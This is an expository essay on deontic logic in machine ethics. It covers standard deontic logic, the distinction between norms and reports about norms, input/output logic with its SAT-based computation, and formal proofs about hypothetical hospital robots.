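# Deontic logic in machine ethics and what its formal choices assume about morality

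## Deontic logic and how machine ethics uses it

Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and prohibition, and what follows from statements about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), Islamic thinkers were comparing duty with necessity by the tenth century, and European thinkers before the fourteenth. Ernst Mally published a first symbolic system in 1926, but its axioms made what ought to be equivalent to what is. The modern field dates from Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951.

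Machine ethics is the attempt to build software and robots that take ethical considerations into account when they act. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 48 such machines, some running and some only specified in detail. The survey covers only what the philosopher James Moor calls explicit ethical agents, whose decisions draw on ethical premises that one can find in the program. An aircraft autopilot doesn't qualify because, although its engineers made it safe, it doesn't reason about safety as a value. Many of the surveyed machines learn from data or calculate probabilities. But a machine that reasons from stated duties needs some logic of duty, and Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, still describe deontic logics as the main tool for this kind of reasoning.

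### A hospital robot

Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital runs a robot that carries medicine to patients and keeps the record of doses. The hospital gives it four norms, a norm being a rule that prescribes, permits or forbids something:

1. Deliver the dose.
2. If you deliver the dose, record it as given.
3. If you do not deliver the dose, do not record it as given.
4. Do not enter a room when the patient asks for privacy.

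A new nurse would understand these norms on first reading, but they are difficult to formalize. Norm 3 applies only after the robot has violated norm 1, and norms 1 and 4 conflict when a patient asks for privacy at medication time.

### Propositions and operators

A proposition is something that is either true or false, such as "the robot delivers the dose". Logicians abbreviate propositions with letters and join them with connectives. They write ¬p for "not p", p ∧ q for "p and q", p ∨ q for "p or q", and p → q for "if p then q". In ordinary logic, p → q is false only when p is true and q is false.

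The truth of a sentence formed with a logical connective such as "and" depends only on whether its parts are true or false. A modal operator turns a proposition into a claim about the way in which that proposition holds. The oldest examples are "necessarily" and "possibly". Deontic logic replaces "necessarily" with "it is obligatory that", written O(p), and uses it to define permission and prohibition. Permission, P(p), is the absence of an obligation to the contrary, ¬O(¬p). Prohibition, F(p), is an obligation to the contrary, O(¬p). Every proposition is then obligatory, forbidden or optional (neither it nor its negation is obligatory). This division relies on an assumption, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the three classes exclude one another only if obligations never conflict.

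Obligation is analogous to necessity, except that whatever is necessary is true, while people and machines sometimes fail to do what they ought to do. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) illustrates this with a car at a stop sign. If the rule is written as "necessarily, the car stops", there is no possible situation in which the car drives through, so nobody can break the rule. A usable logic of norms has to let O(p) be true while p is false.

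### Standard deontic logic

The benchmark system goes by the name of standard deontic logic, or SDL. It takes over the whole of ordinary propositional logic, including the rule that lets one pass from p and p → q to q, and adds two axioms and a rule for O:

- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)).
- Axiom D: O(p) → ¬O(¬p).
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then O(p) is a theorem.

Logicians call the resulting system KD, after its axioms K and D. Let d stand for "the robot delivers the dose" and r for "the robot records the dose as given". Suppose it is obligatory that the robot records the dose if it delivers it, O(d → r), and obligatory that it delivers the dose, O(d). By K, it is then obligatory that the robot records the dose, O(r). By D, the robot is never obliged both to deliver the dose and not to deliver it.

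Necessitation applies only to statements that logic alone can prove, so it does not imply that whatever happens ought to happen. One such statement is d ∨ ¬d, so SDL makes it obligatory that the robot either delivers the dose or does not. That obligation has little use, and hardly anyone defends the rule on ethical grounds. Logicians keep the rule because it places SDL in a family of modal logics that they already understand well.

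Necessitation and K together imply inheritance, the rule that if p entails q and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory too. Suppose that p → q is a theorem. Necessitation gives O(p → q), and K turns this into O(p) → O(q). The rule seems useful when it tells us that a robot obliged to deliver a dose and record it is obliged to deliver it. But "the robot delivers the dose" also entails "the robot delivers the dose or throws it away". By inheritance, a robot obliged to deliver the dose is therefore obliged to deliver it or throw it away, which is the source of Ross's paradox.

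### Ideal worlds

The axioms determine which formulas can be derived. Logicians define the formulas' meaning using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. For each world, the modeller specifies which worlds are ideal relative to it, meaning that everything obligatory in the original world is done in them. O(p) is true at a world if p holds in all of its ideal worlds, and P(p) is true if p holds in at least one. The only condition, called seriality, is that every world has at least one ideal world.

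Three worlds are enough to see this at work. Let l stand for "the robot takes the lift".

| World | d (delivers) | r (records) | l (takes the lift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1, the actual world | false | false | false |
| w2 | true | true | true |
| w3 | true | true | false |

Let w2 and w3 be the ideal worlds from the standpoint of all three worlds. At w1, O(d) is true because the robot delivers in both ideal worlds, but d is false. The robot has therefore broken a duty, and the model can represent this breach. The logic of necessity could not do so in the car example. Taking the lift is optional because the robot takes it in one ideal world and not in the other. O(r) is also true at w1, although the robot has delivered nothing there and norm 3 forbids it to make the entry. This clash is at the root of Chisholm's paradox.

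A formula is valid if it is true at every world of every model that meets the seriality condition. O(d) is not valid, because it becomes false if we change w3 so that the robot delivers nothing there. Axiom D is valid. If O(p) is true at a world, p holds in all of that world's ideal worlds, and by seriality there is at least one. ¬p is false in that ideal world, so O(¬p) is false. Without seriality, a world might have no ideal worlds. Every proposition would then hold in all of them, since there would be no counterexample, and the robot would be obliged both to deliver and not to deliver.

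SDL is neutral about ethics in that it lets the modeller call any worlds ideal. A code that requires the robot to steal morphine can be modelled just as well as one that forbids it. But SDL rules out conflicts between duties, because D holds for every code anyone could enter. D is therefore a semantic commitment, meaning something a formalism makes true or valid whatever norms its users put into it.

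### From a code to a verdict

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) sets out the procedure that much of the field still follows. Human overseers choose an ethical code written in English, and engineers translate it into formulas of a deontic logic. The engineers add a vocabulary for the setting (patients, medications, procedures), general truths such as the ordering of moments in time, and local facts such as the hospital's floor plan. The robot performs an action only if an automated reasoner first proves from these premises that the action is permissible. If the reasoner reaches no verdict, the robot pauses while humans work out the answer.

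That standard is strict. Axiom D yields P(d) from O(d), so the medicine robot may deliver. But the four norms don't cover lifts, and SDL derives neither P(l) nor F(l) from them. A robot limited to provably permissible actions would wait at the lift for a human, while one barred only from provably forbidden actions would ride up. The two designs use the same norms and logic but differ in how they treat actions the norms don't cover.

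Bringsjord and colleagues test the procedure on an imaginary intensive care unit with two robots on night duty. The first could switch off a patient's life support to free organs for five people on waiting lists. The second could delay a patient's costly painkiller to save the hospital money. SDL cannot refer to agents, so the team uses a richer logic from John Horty that can express that a particular robot ought to see to it that something happens. Of the four candidate codes, one requires the killing, one forbids the delay, one requires both harms and one forbids both. For each code, the reasoner must determine whether the best outcome, in which the first patient lives and the second gets the painkiller without delay, provably follows. It follows only from the code that forbids both harms. The code that forbids only the delay fails because it does not constrain the first robot.

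The result depends on how the humans ranked the outcomes and on their assumption that the robots carry out their obligations, at least those of a specially stringent kind. The humans made the ethical judgments when they chose these premises. The proofs are then easy, as the team itself remarks.

Builders have used three kinds of formalism for this pipeline. Some use a modal logic, either SDL or a richer one, with a theorem prover or a model checker, a program that searches every state of a model for violations. Bringsjord's team began with this approach, and *Formal Raising* (2026) describes newer examples. Priya and Rao combine deontic and temporal operators to verify fairness and explainability in loan-prediction systems and in COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Ghosh and Smith class a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and check its behaviour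 as its surroundings change. Other builders use an event calculus, a formalism for stating which facts hold at which times and how events change them. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* uses the deontic cognitive event calculus, which adds operators for duties and for mental states such as belief. Still others write the code as a logic program, a set of if-then rules that a solver executes. Engesser and Ciabattoni credit this approach with practical implementations. Such programs commonly use negation as failure, which treats "not p" as established when p cannot be derived.

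### Why builders write the rules out

A machine could instead learn its norms from examples, as a self-driving car might learn traffic law from recorded driving. Shea-Blymyer points out that the engineer then has no direct way to enforce a particular norm, and no clear method for predicting how a change in the training data will alter the norms the car follows.

Bringsjord and colleagues are mainly concerned with trust. A robot that has passed every test so far may still fail the next one, whereas a proof covers every case that satisfies its premises. They also want proofs that people can read. Many theorem provers use resolution, which is efficient for computers but nearly impossible for people to follow, so the team prefers natural deduction, in which one makes a supposition and draws consequences from it, much as a mathematician would on paper. Nallur, Dennis and colleagues explain in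 *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* that checking such a proof is simple, because a program compares each step with a list of allowed inference patterns.

An auditor can use the same trail afterwards. *Springdrift* (2026) presents a system for agents built on large language models. An experimental component of the system grades conflicts between norms by severity, then applies eight rules in a fixed order to convert the grades into a verdict of Prohibited, Constrained or Flourishing. Each verdict includes a list of the rules that fired, in order. The component is strictly a priority system, not a deontic logic, but it was built for the same reason that earlier builders turned to logic.

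The value of a proof depends on its premises. Louise Dennis, who co-wrote the position paper with Nallur, gives the example of a smart home governed by a principle that forbids intending any harm, even for a good end. If there is a fire at night, the house should turn on the lights so that people can escape. But lights use electricity, and if an engineer has listed consuming resources as a harm and the system treats that harm as intended, it will leave the lights off even though its reasoning is valid. Tolmeijer and colleagues make the general point that proving a machine correct presupposes a correct and widely accepted specification, which is a large assumption in ethics.

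Bringsjord and his colleague Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu go further in the same position paper and claim that machine learning alone could not automate ethics, because ethical principles are declarative statements and learned systems cannot express them. Dennis disagrees, and allows that learning may suffice in some settings. The case for explicit rules does not depend on the stronger claim, because it concerns what an outsider can check and would stand even if a learned system behaved impeccably.

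### Three kinds of commitment

An engineer who chooses SDL for the medicine robot accepts the inferences it makes valid, including axiom D and inheritance. A critic can object to either without holding any view about what obligations are. Someone who thinks a person can face two irreconcilable duties, for example, has reason to reject D. This disagreement will affect the output, because a code that yields both O(d) and O(¬d) is inconsistent under SDL.

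The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that different accounts of what makes an ought-formula true can yield the same theorems. Instead of marking certain worlds as ideal, a modeller can rank all worlds from better to worse and count O(p) as true when p holds in all the best ones. If some world is always best, the theorems are those of SDL. Stig Kanger defined O(p) as "necessarily, if all normative demands are met, then p", and his basic system also proves the same formulas about O as SDL. Under Alan Ross Anderson's nearly equivalent definition, O(p) means that, necessarily, if p fails, there is liability to a sanction. One may therefore hold that a robot must deliver a dose because it does so in the best worlds, because the rules demand it, or because failure carries a penalty, and no SDL theorem will decide between these accounts. The choice of definition can still affect the theorems,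 because if Kanger's necessity is of the kind that implies truth, his system also proves O(O(p) → p), "it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled", which SDL does not.

The machines themselves may lack this second kind of commitment. Bringsjord and colleagues encode the axioms and inference rules of their logic but explicitly leave out its semantics. Their reasoner manipulates the obligation operator O by rule, and any view about what makes its obligations true belongs to the people who designed or deployed the system.

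Writing O(d) can either give an order or report one. When the hospital's chief pharmacist enters O(d) into the robot's configuration, she is giving an order, and many philosophers hold that orders are neither true nor false. When an auditor reads the configuration and writes O(d) in a report, he is stating that the hospital's code contains this order, and he may be mistaken. The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* calls the first a norm and the second a normative proposition, and *Deontic Logic* by Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues similarly distinguishes a logic of imperatives from a logic of normative propositions. The ideal-worlds semantics gives O(d) a truth value at every world, which suits the auditor's report well enough, but how it applies to the pharmacist's order is much less clear.

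## Deciding whether a formula is a norm or a report about norms

Someone who finds O(d) in the robot's memory cannot tell from the symbols whether it is the pharmacist's order or the auditor's report. A builder has to settle this early, because some inferences are safe on only one reading.

Von Wright, who holds that orders are neither true nor false, analysed the ambiguity between norms and reports about norms in *Norm and action* (1963). He calls a report about a norm a norm-proposition. A norm-proposition about an order states that somebody has given the order and that it is in force. Grammar doesn't separate norms from norm-propositions. In *Norms Language and Truth*, a chapter of the same book, von Wright cites a sentence in the Finnish constitution stating that the President assumes office on 1 March after the election. The sentence has the form of a description but lays down what the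 President ought to do. He adds that when people are wrong about the rules of chess, their belief about a rule is false, never the rule itself.

Negation shows the difference between a norm and a report about norms. The formula ¬O(d) reads "it is not the case that the robot ought to deliver". Von Wright finds three possible meanings in a parallel sentence about opening a window. Applied to the robot, they are an order not to deliver, a permission not to deliver, and the observation that nobody has ordered a delivery. Only the observation can be true or false. If ¬O(d) is a norm, he argues, it must be the permission, because he wants every norm to have exactly one negation and double negation to return the original norm. The order not to deliver is the only norm that can negate "you may deliver", so it cannot also negate the order to deliver.

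"And" and "or" cause similar trouble. "Shut the window and open the door" joins two orders, but the result has no truth value that could depend on the truth of its parts. Von Wright therefore reads any formula that joins O-formulas by logical connectives as a report, including axiom D, O(p) → ¬O(¬p). He admits that he doesn't know whether the resulting logic is best described as a logic of norms or of reports, because its special laws seem to reflect properties of the norms themselves. Twenty years later, *Norms of higher order* (von Wright, 1983) used the same pairing of orders with contrary permissions to argue that the theorems of SDL are "normative tautologies". Philosophers still haven't settled whether norms can stand in logical inferences at all. This question is known as Jørgensen's dilemma, and Hilpinen (2006) recalls that David Makinson called it "a fundamental problem of deontic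 logic".

The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin gave separate logics to norms and norm-propositions, which are reports about norms. Åqvist (2008), in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*, supplies axioms for versions of both. Alchourrón and Bulygin also distinguish two views of what a norm is. On the "hyletic" view, a norm is the meaning of a sentence, much as a proposition is. On the "expressive" view, whether something is a norm depends on what a speaker does with a proposition. Weinberger, in a reply to them, traces the expressive view to the theory of speech acts, according to which commanding, asserting and asking are all things one does with a proposition. One can hold this view about orders without accepting expressivism about ethics. If the view is right, orders have no logical relations to one another, and the only logic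 left is the logic of reports about norms.

### Gaps and two kinds of permission

The robot's four norms don't mention lifts. Consider two reports an auditor might file:

- The code does not forbid the robot to take the lift.
- The code permits the robot to take the lift.

If "permits" means that the code contains a permission, the first report is true and the second is false. SDL cannot distinguish the two reports, because it defines P(l) as ¬O(¬l). That definition is reasonable for a complete code, in which every act is either forbidden or allowed, but it is a mistake for a code with gaps, such as any hospital's.

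Deontic logicians mark the difference with the terms weak and strong permission. An act is weakly permitted if the code does not forbid it, and strongly permitted if the code expressly allows it. The robot has weak permission to take the lift and to photograph the patients, because nobody thought to forbid either. A builder who treats weak permission as sufficient for action therefore lets the robot do whatever the code's drafters failed to foresee.

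The two kinds of permission also behave differently when the code changes. Suppose the hospital later bans robots from the lifts. If the robot had only weak permission, the ban removes that permission without conflict. If the code expressly allowed robots to use the lifts, it now contains both a permission and a prohibition for the same act, and somebody has to decide which prevails.

Not everyone accepts that strong permission is a separate kind of norm. The Danish jurist Ross (1968), in *Directives and Norms*, disputes von Wright's claim that permission cannot be defined as the negation of obligation. His objection has some merit, because telling the robot that it may use the lift does not change its duties if no norm prohibited it. But an express permission does record that somebody considered the matter, which an auditor will want to know.

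In SDL, the four norms entail neither P(l) nor F(l), so even weak permission does not follow automatically. A logic program can derive it using negation as failure.

### Contradictory codes

Suppose a ward manager worries about a faulty drawer in the robot and adds a fifth norm, "Do not deliver the dose". She forgets to delete norm 1. The code now contains both O(d) and O(¬d).

Axiom D makes this code inconsistent under SDL. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover can now show that the robot may open the morphine cabinet. The auditor's description of the code is still consistent. He writes that the code contains an order to deliver and that it contains an order not to deliver, and both statements are true. The first would be contradicted by the statement that the code contains *no* order to deliver, but he has not said that. On his reading, axiom D means that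 the hospital never issues contrary orders, which the manager has just made false.

Von Wright would question whether contradictory orders can exist. He says that someone can shout "Shut the window and leave it open", but he doubts that this commands anything. On his account, a command expresses a will to make somebody do something, and nobody can be made to do the impossible. This rules out a single order with impossible content. The implication is less clear for the manager's slip, where the robot could obey either order taken alone.

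Innala (2000), in *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic*, bases an objection on the auditor's tolerance. Lawgivers overlook consequences and forget old rules, so contradictory codes are possible on the reporting interpretation. Other familiar theorems fail too. In SDL, O(r) follows from O(d ∧ r), but a code may contain "deliver the dose and record it" without containing "record the dose". If O(p) means strictly that p's obligation is written in the code, one cannot even replace p with a logically equivalent sentence. Innala concludes that little remains of deontic logic on this reading beyond ordinary propositional logic. For example, O(p) → O(p) is still valid, but only because any sentence implies itself.

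The natural reply is that an auditor cares about what a code implies as well as what it contains. A hospital that orders delivery and recording could hardly claim that it never ordered recording. Innala anticipates this reply and notes that von Wright came to see that such theorems need further assumptions about the rationality of whoever issues the norms. Anyone who gives this reply must therefore say exactly what it means for a code to imply an obligation. Input/output logic offers several precise answers.

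### Input/output logic

Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. They intended it as "a way of using the classical one" rather than as a new non-classical logic (quoted in De Domenico, Farjami and colleagues, *Subordination Algebras as Semantic Environment of Input/Output Logic*, 2022). In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), read "given a, x ought to be the case". Other systems would write O(x | a), a formula one can negate or join to other formulas. The pair is instead an entry in a list. It has no truth value, and the language has no way to negate it.

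The user supplies a set of norms N and a set of sentences A describing the situation. An output operation then computes out(N, A), the set of sentences that ought to be true in that situation. There are four basic operations:

- **Simple-minded output** takes everything that follows logically from the input, collects the requirement of each norm whose condition is among those sentences, and adds whatever follows from these requirements.
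- **Basic output** also reasons by cases. It considers every complete way of filling in the details that the input leaves open and keeps only what comes out in all of them.
- **Reusable output** works like simple-minded output but feeds the obligations back in as if they had been met, until no further norm applies.
- **Basic reusable output** combines reasoning by cases with reuse.

Suppose the ward adds three norms about controlled drugs. If the drug is an opioid, a nurse must witness the dose. If the drug is a sedative, a nurse must witness the dose. If a nurse witnesses the dose, she must sign for it. If o, s, w and g stand for opioid, sedative, witness and signature, then N is {(o, w), (s, w), (w, g)}. The robot may know that the drug is an opioid, or, because the label is smudged, it may know only that the drug is either an opioid or a sedative.

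| Operation | Input: o | Input: o ∨ s |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded | w | nothing |
| Basic | w | w |
| Reusable | w, g | nothing |
| Basic reusable | w, g | w, g |

The table leaves out logical consequences of the listed sentences, including tautologies. With the smudged label, simple-minded output gives no obligation, because neither o nor s follows from "o or s". Basic output gives an obligation to have a witness, because that obligation holds in both cases. It gives no obligation to have a signature, because the third norm applies only if a nurse does witness the dose, and the input does not establish that. Basic reusable output treats the required witness as part of the input, so the third norm applies and a signature is obligatory too.

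Each row is a different account of what the ward's code implies. A hospital lawyer might well say that a witness is necessary whether or not the label is smudged, which would rule out two of the four operations. It is harder to say whether the signature is obligatory before any nurse has arrived.

The sentence o never appears in the output for the input o. The fact that the drug is an opioid doesn't make it obligatory that it be one. This separation also means that a norm still holds when it is violated. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) illustrates this with a prohibition on killing. In the robot's case, if norm 1 is a pair with an empty condition and the input states that the robot has not delivered, the output still contains d. If the engineer had written norm 1 as an ordinary sentence, "the robot delivers", the same fact would have contradicted it.

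An auditor can therefore find violations by comparing the two sets, input and output. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez et al., 2017) illustrates this with rules for holiday cottages. If the input includes the fact that there is a dog and the output requires that there be none, somebody has broken a rule. If the input includes the fact that there is no dog, the owner has complied. The comparison depends on keeping the sets separate, and some of that separation is lost in variants that copy the input into the output. With reasoning by cases, these variants reduce to classical logic.

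Input/output logic still has semantic commitments. All four operations keep inheritance, so a builder who leaves SDL to avoid deriving the obligation to deliver the dose or throw it away will still derive it. Axiom D is absent, so the manager's contradictory code no longer conflicts with the logic. But the output contains both d and ¬d, along with everything that follows from them, which is every sentence.

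Makinson and van der Torre dealt with this in a later version, constrained input/output logic. It uses the largest sets of norms whose joint output is consistent with a list of constraints, such as facts that nobody can now change. The manager's code gives two such sets, one without norm 1 and one without norm 5. A cautious user accepts only what both sets produce, while a credulous user accepts anything that either set produces.

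### Computing the output

Until recently, most work on automating input/output logic addressed only whether a given sentence belongs to the output. Steen instead computes a finite list of sentences from which the whole output follows. He argues that an agent in a new situation needs such a list, because otherwise it must guess which obligations might apply and test them individually, and it could miss an important one.

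His method reduces the task to queries for a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of propositional formulas can all be true together. For simple-minded output, the procedure checks whether the input could be true while a norm's condition is false. If it could not, the condition follows from the input, and the procedure adds the norm's requirement to the list of obligations. This takes one query per norm, or n queries for a code of n norms. For reusable output, the procedure repeats these checks with the new obligations added to the input, which takes on the order of n² queries at worst.

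Reasoning by cases takes more computation. The procedure must find groups of norms in which at least one must apply, though the input does not determine which. With the smudged label, the opioid and sedative norms form such a group, and both require a witness. The number of groups can grow exponentially with the size of the code. For basic reusable output, the procedure first adds every norm to the input as an ordinary if-then sentence, so norms do become true-or-false sentences during the calculation. Computing constrained output may require examining every subset of the norms. Nine norms have 512 subsets and forty have about a trillion, although Steen describes optimisations that should help in practice.

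Steen built a prototype called *rio* and tested it on a real legal dispute. In May 2020 the German Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow the Court of Justice of the European Union on the European Central Bank's bond-buying programme, because it considered the European court's method unsound. Steen encoded the dispute in nine norms, including one that treats the omission of a particular assessment as an error of method and another that treats it as sound. Without constraints, *rio* returned only a contradiction, but with them it found three maximal consistent sets of norms. Steen interprets one set as the European court's view and the other two as the German court's. The German court has two because its duty to follow European rulings conflicts with its duty to disregard rulings made outside the European court's powers.

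The case study shows how the reporting reading can help a lawyer, who can use the three sets without first deciding which court was right. It does not show that *rio* could handle a statute book, because the encoding is small and Steen chose the norms himself. Others have applied the approach to larger texts, as in the DAPRECO knowledge base, which encodes much of the European Union's data protection regulation in a related input/output logic.

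### Whether a report can move a robot

A reporting system can accurately represent a bad or contradictory code, because listing a norm does not mean endorsing it. Innala considers this a weakness. He argues that the contents of actual codes have minimal relevance to what people really ought to do, since a code may express only the will of a dictator. He would rather treat "John ought not to pour boiling water over Katie" as true whether or not any authority has forbidden the act. On that view, O(d) states what the robot ought to do, rather than being the pharmacist's order or the auditor's report, and its truth does not depend on the hospital's paperwork.

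The robot's builder faces a more practical version of the objection. Suppose the robot's memory contains the true report that the ward's code requires delivery. This implies nothing about what the robot will do, or even should do, just as a visitor who reads the code on the wall doesn't acquire a duty to hand out medicine. Adding the report "the code requires robots to obey the code" doesn't help, because it is one more report. The builder eventually has to connect the output to the part of the program that selects actions. Besold and colleagues describe obligations as motivational in the sense that an obligation sets up a goal, even if changed circumstances later override it.

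I think the critics are right that a report gives the robot no reason to act, but this objection to reporting systems is weaker than it looks. Builders can connect reports to the robot's actions. If they do so outside the logic, the hospital can see where it decided that this code should govern this robot, and can disconnect a faulty code without changing the reasoner.

Some philosophers doubt that the two uses exclude each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an official who tells a driver "You may park here for one hour" may grant the permission and thereby make the sentence true. The pharmacist's entry could work the same way if the robot's memory is the only place where the ward keeps its code. Typing O(d) would then both create the duty and record it.

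Designers also disagree about whether the notation should distinguish norms from reports about them. Von Wright kept one set of symbols with two interpretations to avoid doubling his notation. Goranko (2020) argues that an adequate logic needs separate syntactic categories for norms, actions and propositions. The input format of *rio* partly does this by marking norms with their own operator and listing facts separately. The extra notation seems worthwhile for software that several teams will maintain.

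### A test for an existing system

Documentation often calls everything in the robot's memory a "norm", so an auditor has to look at how the program uses an entry. He can remove norm 1 from the ward's written code, leave O(d) in the robot's memory, and run the robot through a simulated medication time.

If O(d) is a report, it is now false. The engineers should treat any answer that still cites norm 1 as a fault in the robot's information and fix it by updating the entry. If O(d) is an order, nothing in the memory has become false, and the robot should keep delivering until someone with the authority to withdraw the order does so. The auditor should run the test on each component separately, because the route-planning module may use O(d) as an order while the module that writes explanations for staff uses it as a report.

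The test needs a written code outside the robot. If the robot's memory holds the only copy, the auditor can instead add O(¬d) beside O(d) and ask which norms the code contains. A component that treats the entries as reports will list both and conclude nothing further, while one that treats them as premises of standard deontic logic (SDL) will derive a contradiction. The auditor can then ask whether the robot may take the lift. The answer "No norm mentions lifts" is a report about the code. If the answer is only "yes", the auditor still has to find out whether somebody granted permission or the program just found no prohibition.

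## Turning a code of conduct into formulas and proving what follows

After a builder decides what the entries in the robot's memory are, somebody has to write the hospital's code in formulas and check what follows from them. The case of the two intensive-care robots is small enough to follow by hand. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello presented it in *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, a paper for a 2005 symposium of AAAI, an association of AI researchers.

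### Four codes and four outcomes

Let t stand for "the life-support robot switches off its patient's life support" and h for "the medication robot holds back its patient's painkiller". The four candidate codes contain these obligations:

| Code | Obligations |
|---|---|
| J | O(t) |
| J* | O(t) and O(h) |
| O | O(¬h) |
| O* | O(¬h) and O(¬t) |

Bringsjord and colleagues describe J as a very harsh utilitarian code and O, whose name is unrelated to the obligation operator, as closer to common sense. J* and O* extend these codes to the other robot. Each obligation enters the reasoner as a conditional, such as "if code J holds, then O(t)", so that a user can suppose one code at a time and see what follows.

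The team then marks each combination of actions as good (+) or bad (−), with exclamation marks for emphasis:

| Life support | Painkiller | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| stays on | arrives on time | +!! |
| stays on | arrives late | − |
| goes off | arrives on time | −! |
| goes off | arrives late | −!! |

They chose symbols over numbers to avoid suggesting that only utility matters, although the logic they took from Horty has a utilitarian semantics.

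Suppose O* holds. The robots then have the obligations O(¬t) and O(¬h). If they do what they ought to do, ¬t and ¬h are true, and the first row of the table gives +!!. The formal version of this condition covers only obligations that a robot is itself obliged to have. The team leaves a human, working with the reasoner, to establish that O(¬t) and O(¬h) are obligations of this kind.

For the other three codes the reasoner returns "no", which means only that +!! does not follow. Code O does not settle whether t holds, so the life-support robot might still leave its patient alone. The formulas also do not make the four outcomes mutually exclusive, so +!! is consistent with J*. Proving that J* leads to the worst outcome requires a separate query for −!!, which does follow.

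The reliability of a "no" also depends on the search for a proof. The 2005 work did not settle whether this search always ends or how to explain a failed search to the user. Later reasoning tools for Horty's logic address both problems.

### The same problem in Hyper

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, solved the problem again with Hyper, a general-purpose theorem prover. They replaced Horty's logic with SDL, citing a published claim that the two are not essentially different. They then translated the SDL formulas in two steps:

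1. They rewrote the formulas in a description logic, a formalism for classes of things and the relations between them. Here the things are possible worlds, and a relation r links each world to its ideal worlds. O(t) becomes the class of worlds from which r leads only to worlds where t holds. Seriality, the condition behind axiom D, becomes the statement that r leads from every world to at least one world.
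2. They turned the result into clauses, which are if-then rules with "and" on the left and "or" on the right. Hyper accepts these as input.

Hyper determines whether any model satisfies all the clauses. To prove a statement, one therefore adds its negation and checks that no model remains. In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) entered the codes, the outcome table, the statement that O* holds, and P(¬+!!), which means that an outcome other than the best is permissible. If P(¬+!!) is true, some ideal world lacks +!!. But O* makes ¬t and ¬h true in every ideal world, and the outcome table then makes +!! true there too. No model can satisfy both conditions, so O* passes. Furbach and colleagues report that only O* does.

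Hyper took about 2.6 seconds, of which 0.05 went to the proof and the rest to the translation. Pellet, a description logic reasoner, took about as long.

An ordinary formula in SDL describes only the actual world, while the proof concerns ideal ones. Furbach and colleagues therefore also put each row of the outcome table inside an obligation operator, as in O(¬t ∧ ¬h → +!!). Without this step, Hyper would find a model in which both robots behave perfectly and the outcome is still not +!!, so O* would fail the test.

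Hyper proved O(+!!), that the best outcome ought to come about. Furbach and colleagues describe this result as showing that the best outcome "will come to pass" under O*, but that conclusion also requires the premise that the robots do what they ought to do. Bringsjord and colleagues stated that premise openly, and it does not follow from SDL.

### What the proof takes on trust

Both proofs show that the patients are safe if the formulas are right and the robots comply. Even if the logic contains no errors, the formulas can be wrong or the robots can fail to comply.

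The most obvious risk is a mistake in translating the code into formulas. In the 2006 paper, the English paraphrase of J* gives the life-support robot the duty to delay the painkiller, while the formula gives that duty to the medication robot. This mistake is harmless because the prover uses only the formula. But if the same mistake occurred in the formula for O*, the ban on switching off life support would apply to the wrong robot.

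The list of actions is also accepted without proof. It has only two entries, so neither robot can call a doctor or give a smaller dose. Even these two can be misread. Bringsjord and colleagues define t as ending life support without human authorization in order to obtain organs, but in the formulas they write it as just "term". The patient is supposed to be weaned off life support as she recovers, so an engineer who reads "term" as any withdrawal of life support would build a robot that refuses to wean her.

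Finally, the proof depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. The table leaves out the five people who will die without the patient's organs. Someone who believes in killing one person to save five would give the highest mark to the row in which life support is turned off and the painkiller arrives on time. None of the four codes guarantees that combination, so all four would then fail. The proof therefore gives this person no reason to change their mind, because the table is built on the assumption that they are wrong.

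Bringsjord and colleagues expect a realistic application to need at most about four million formulas. They argue that provers can handle that many, but it is less clear how people would check them all.

### Where to put the "if"

Norm 2 requires the medicine robot to record the dose if it delivers it. If d means "the robot delivers" and r means "the robot records", a builder can write the norm as O(d → r) or as d → O(r). In SDL, O(d → r) and d do not together imply O(r), because the obligation concerns ideal worlds, while d is a fact about the actual one. Furbach and colleagues prefer d → O(r), which yields O(r) as soon as the robot delivers.

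That choice also rules out inferring "not d" from "not r". The formula d → r would allow this inference because it is equivalent to ¬r → ¬d. But d → O(r) is equivalent to ¬O(r) → ¬d, "if the robot has no duty to record, it has not delivered", which doesn't help an auditor who finds a blank record and wants to know whether something has gone wrong.

Furbach and Schon (2014), in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, met this problem when they formalized the Wason selection task, a psychological experiment in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. They fixed it by adding a second norm, which in the robot's case would be ¬r → O(¬d). This works for the cards, but in the hospital it would cause a contradiction whenever the record is blank, as it is every morning before the first round. The added norm would then yield O(¬d), while norm 1 requires O(d).

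### Comparing logics in one prover

*A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, by Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, defines many deontic logics inside a single one, higher-order logic, which allows statements about properties and functions as well as individual things. This makes the logics easier to compare than if each had its own translation. A proposition becomes a function that assigns true or false to each world. O becomes a function that takes a proposition p and returns a proposition true at exactly those worlds whose ideal worlds all satisfy p. A builder who distrusts SDL can try a different logic by changing the definition of O and keeping the same provers. The approach later became known as LogiKEy.

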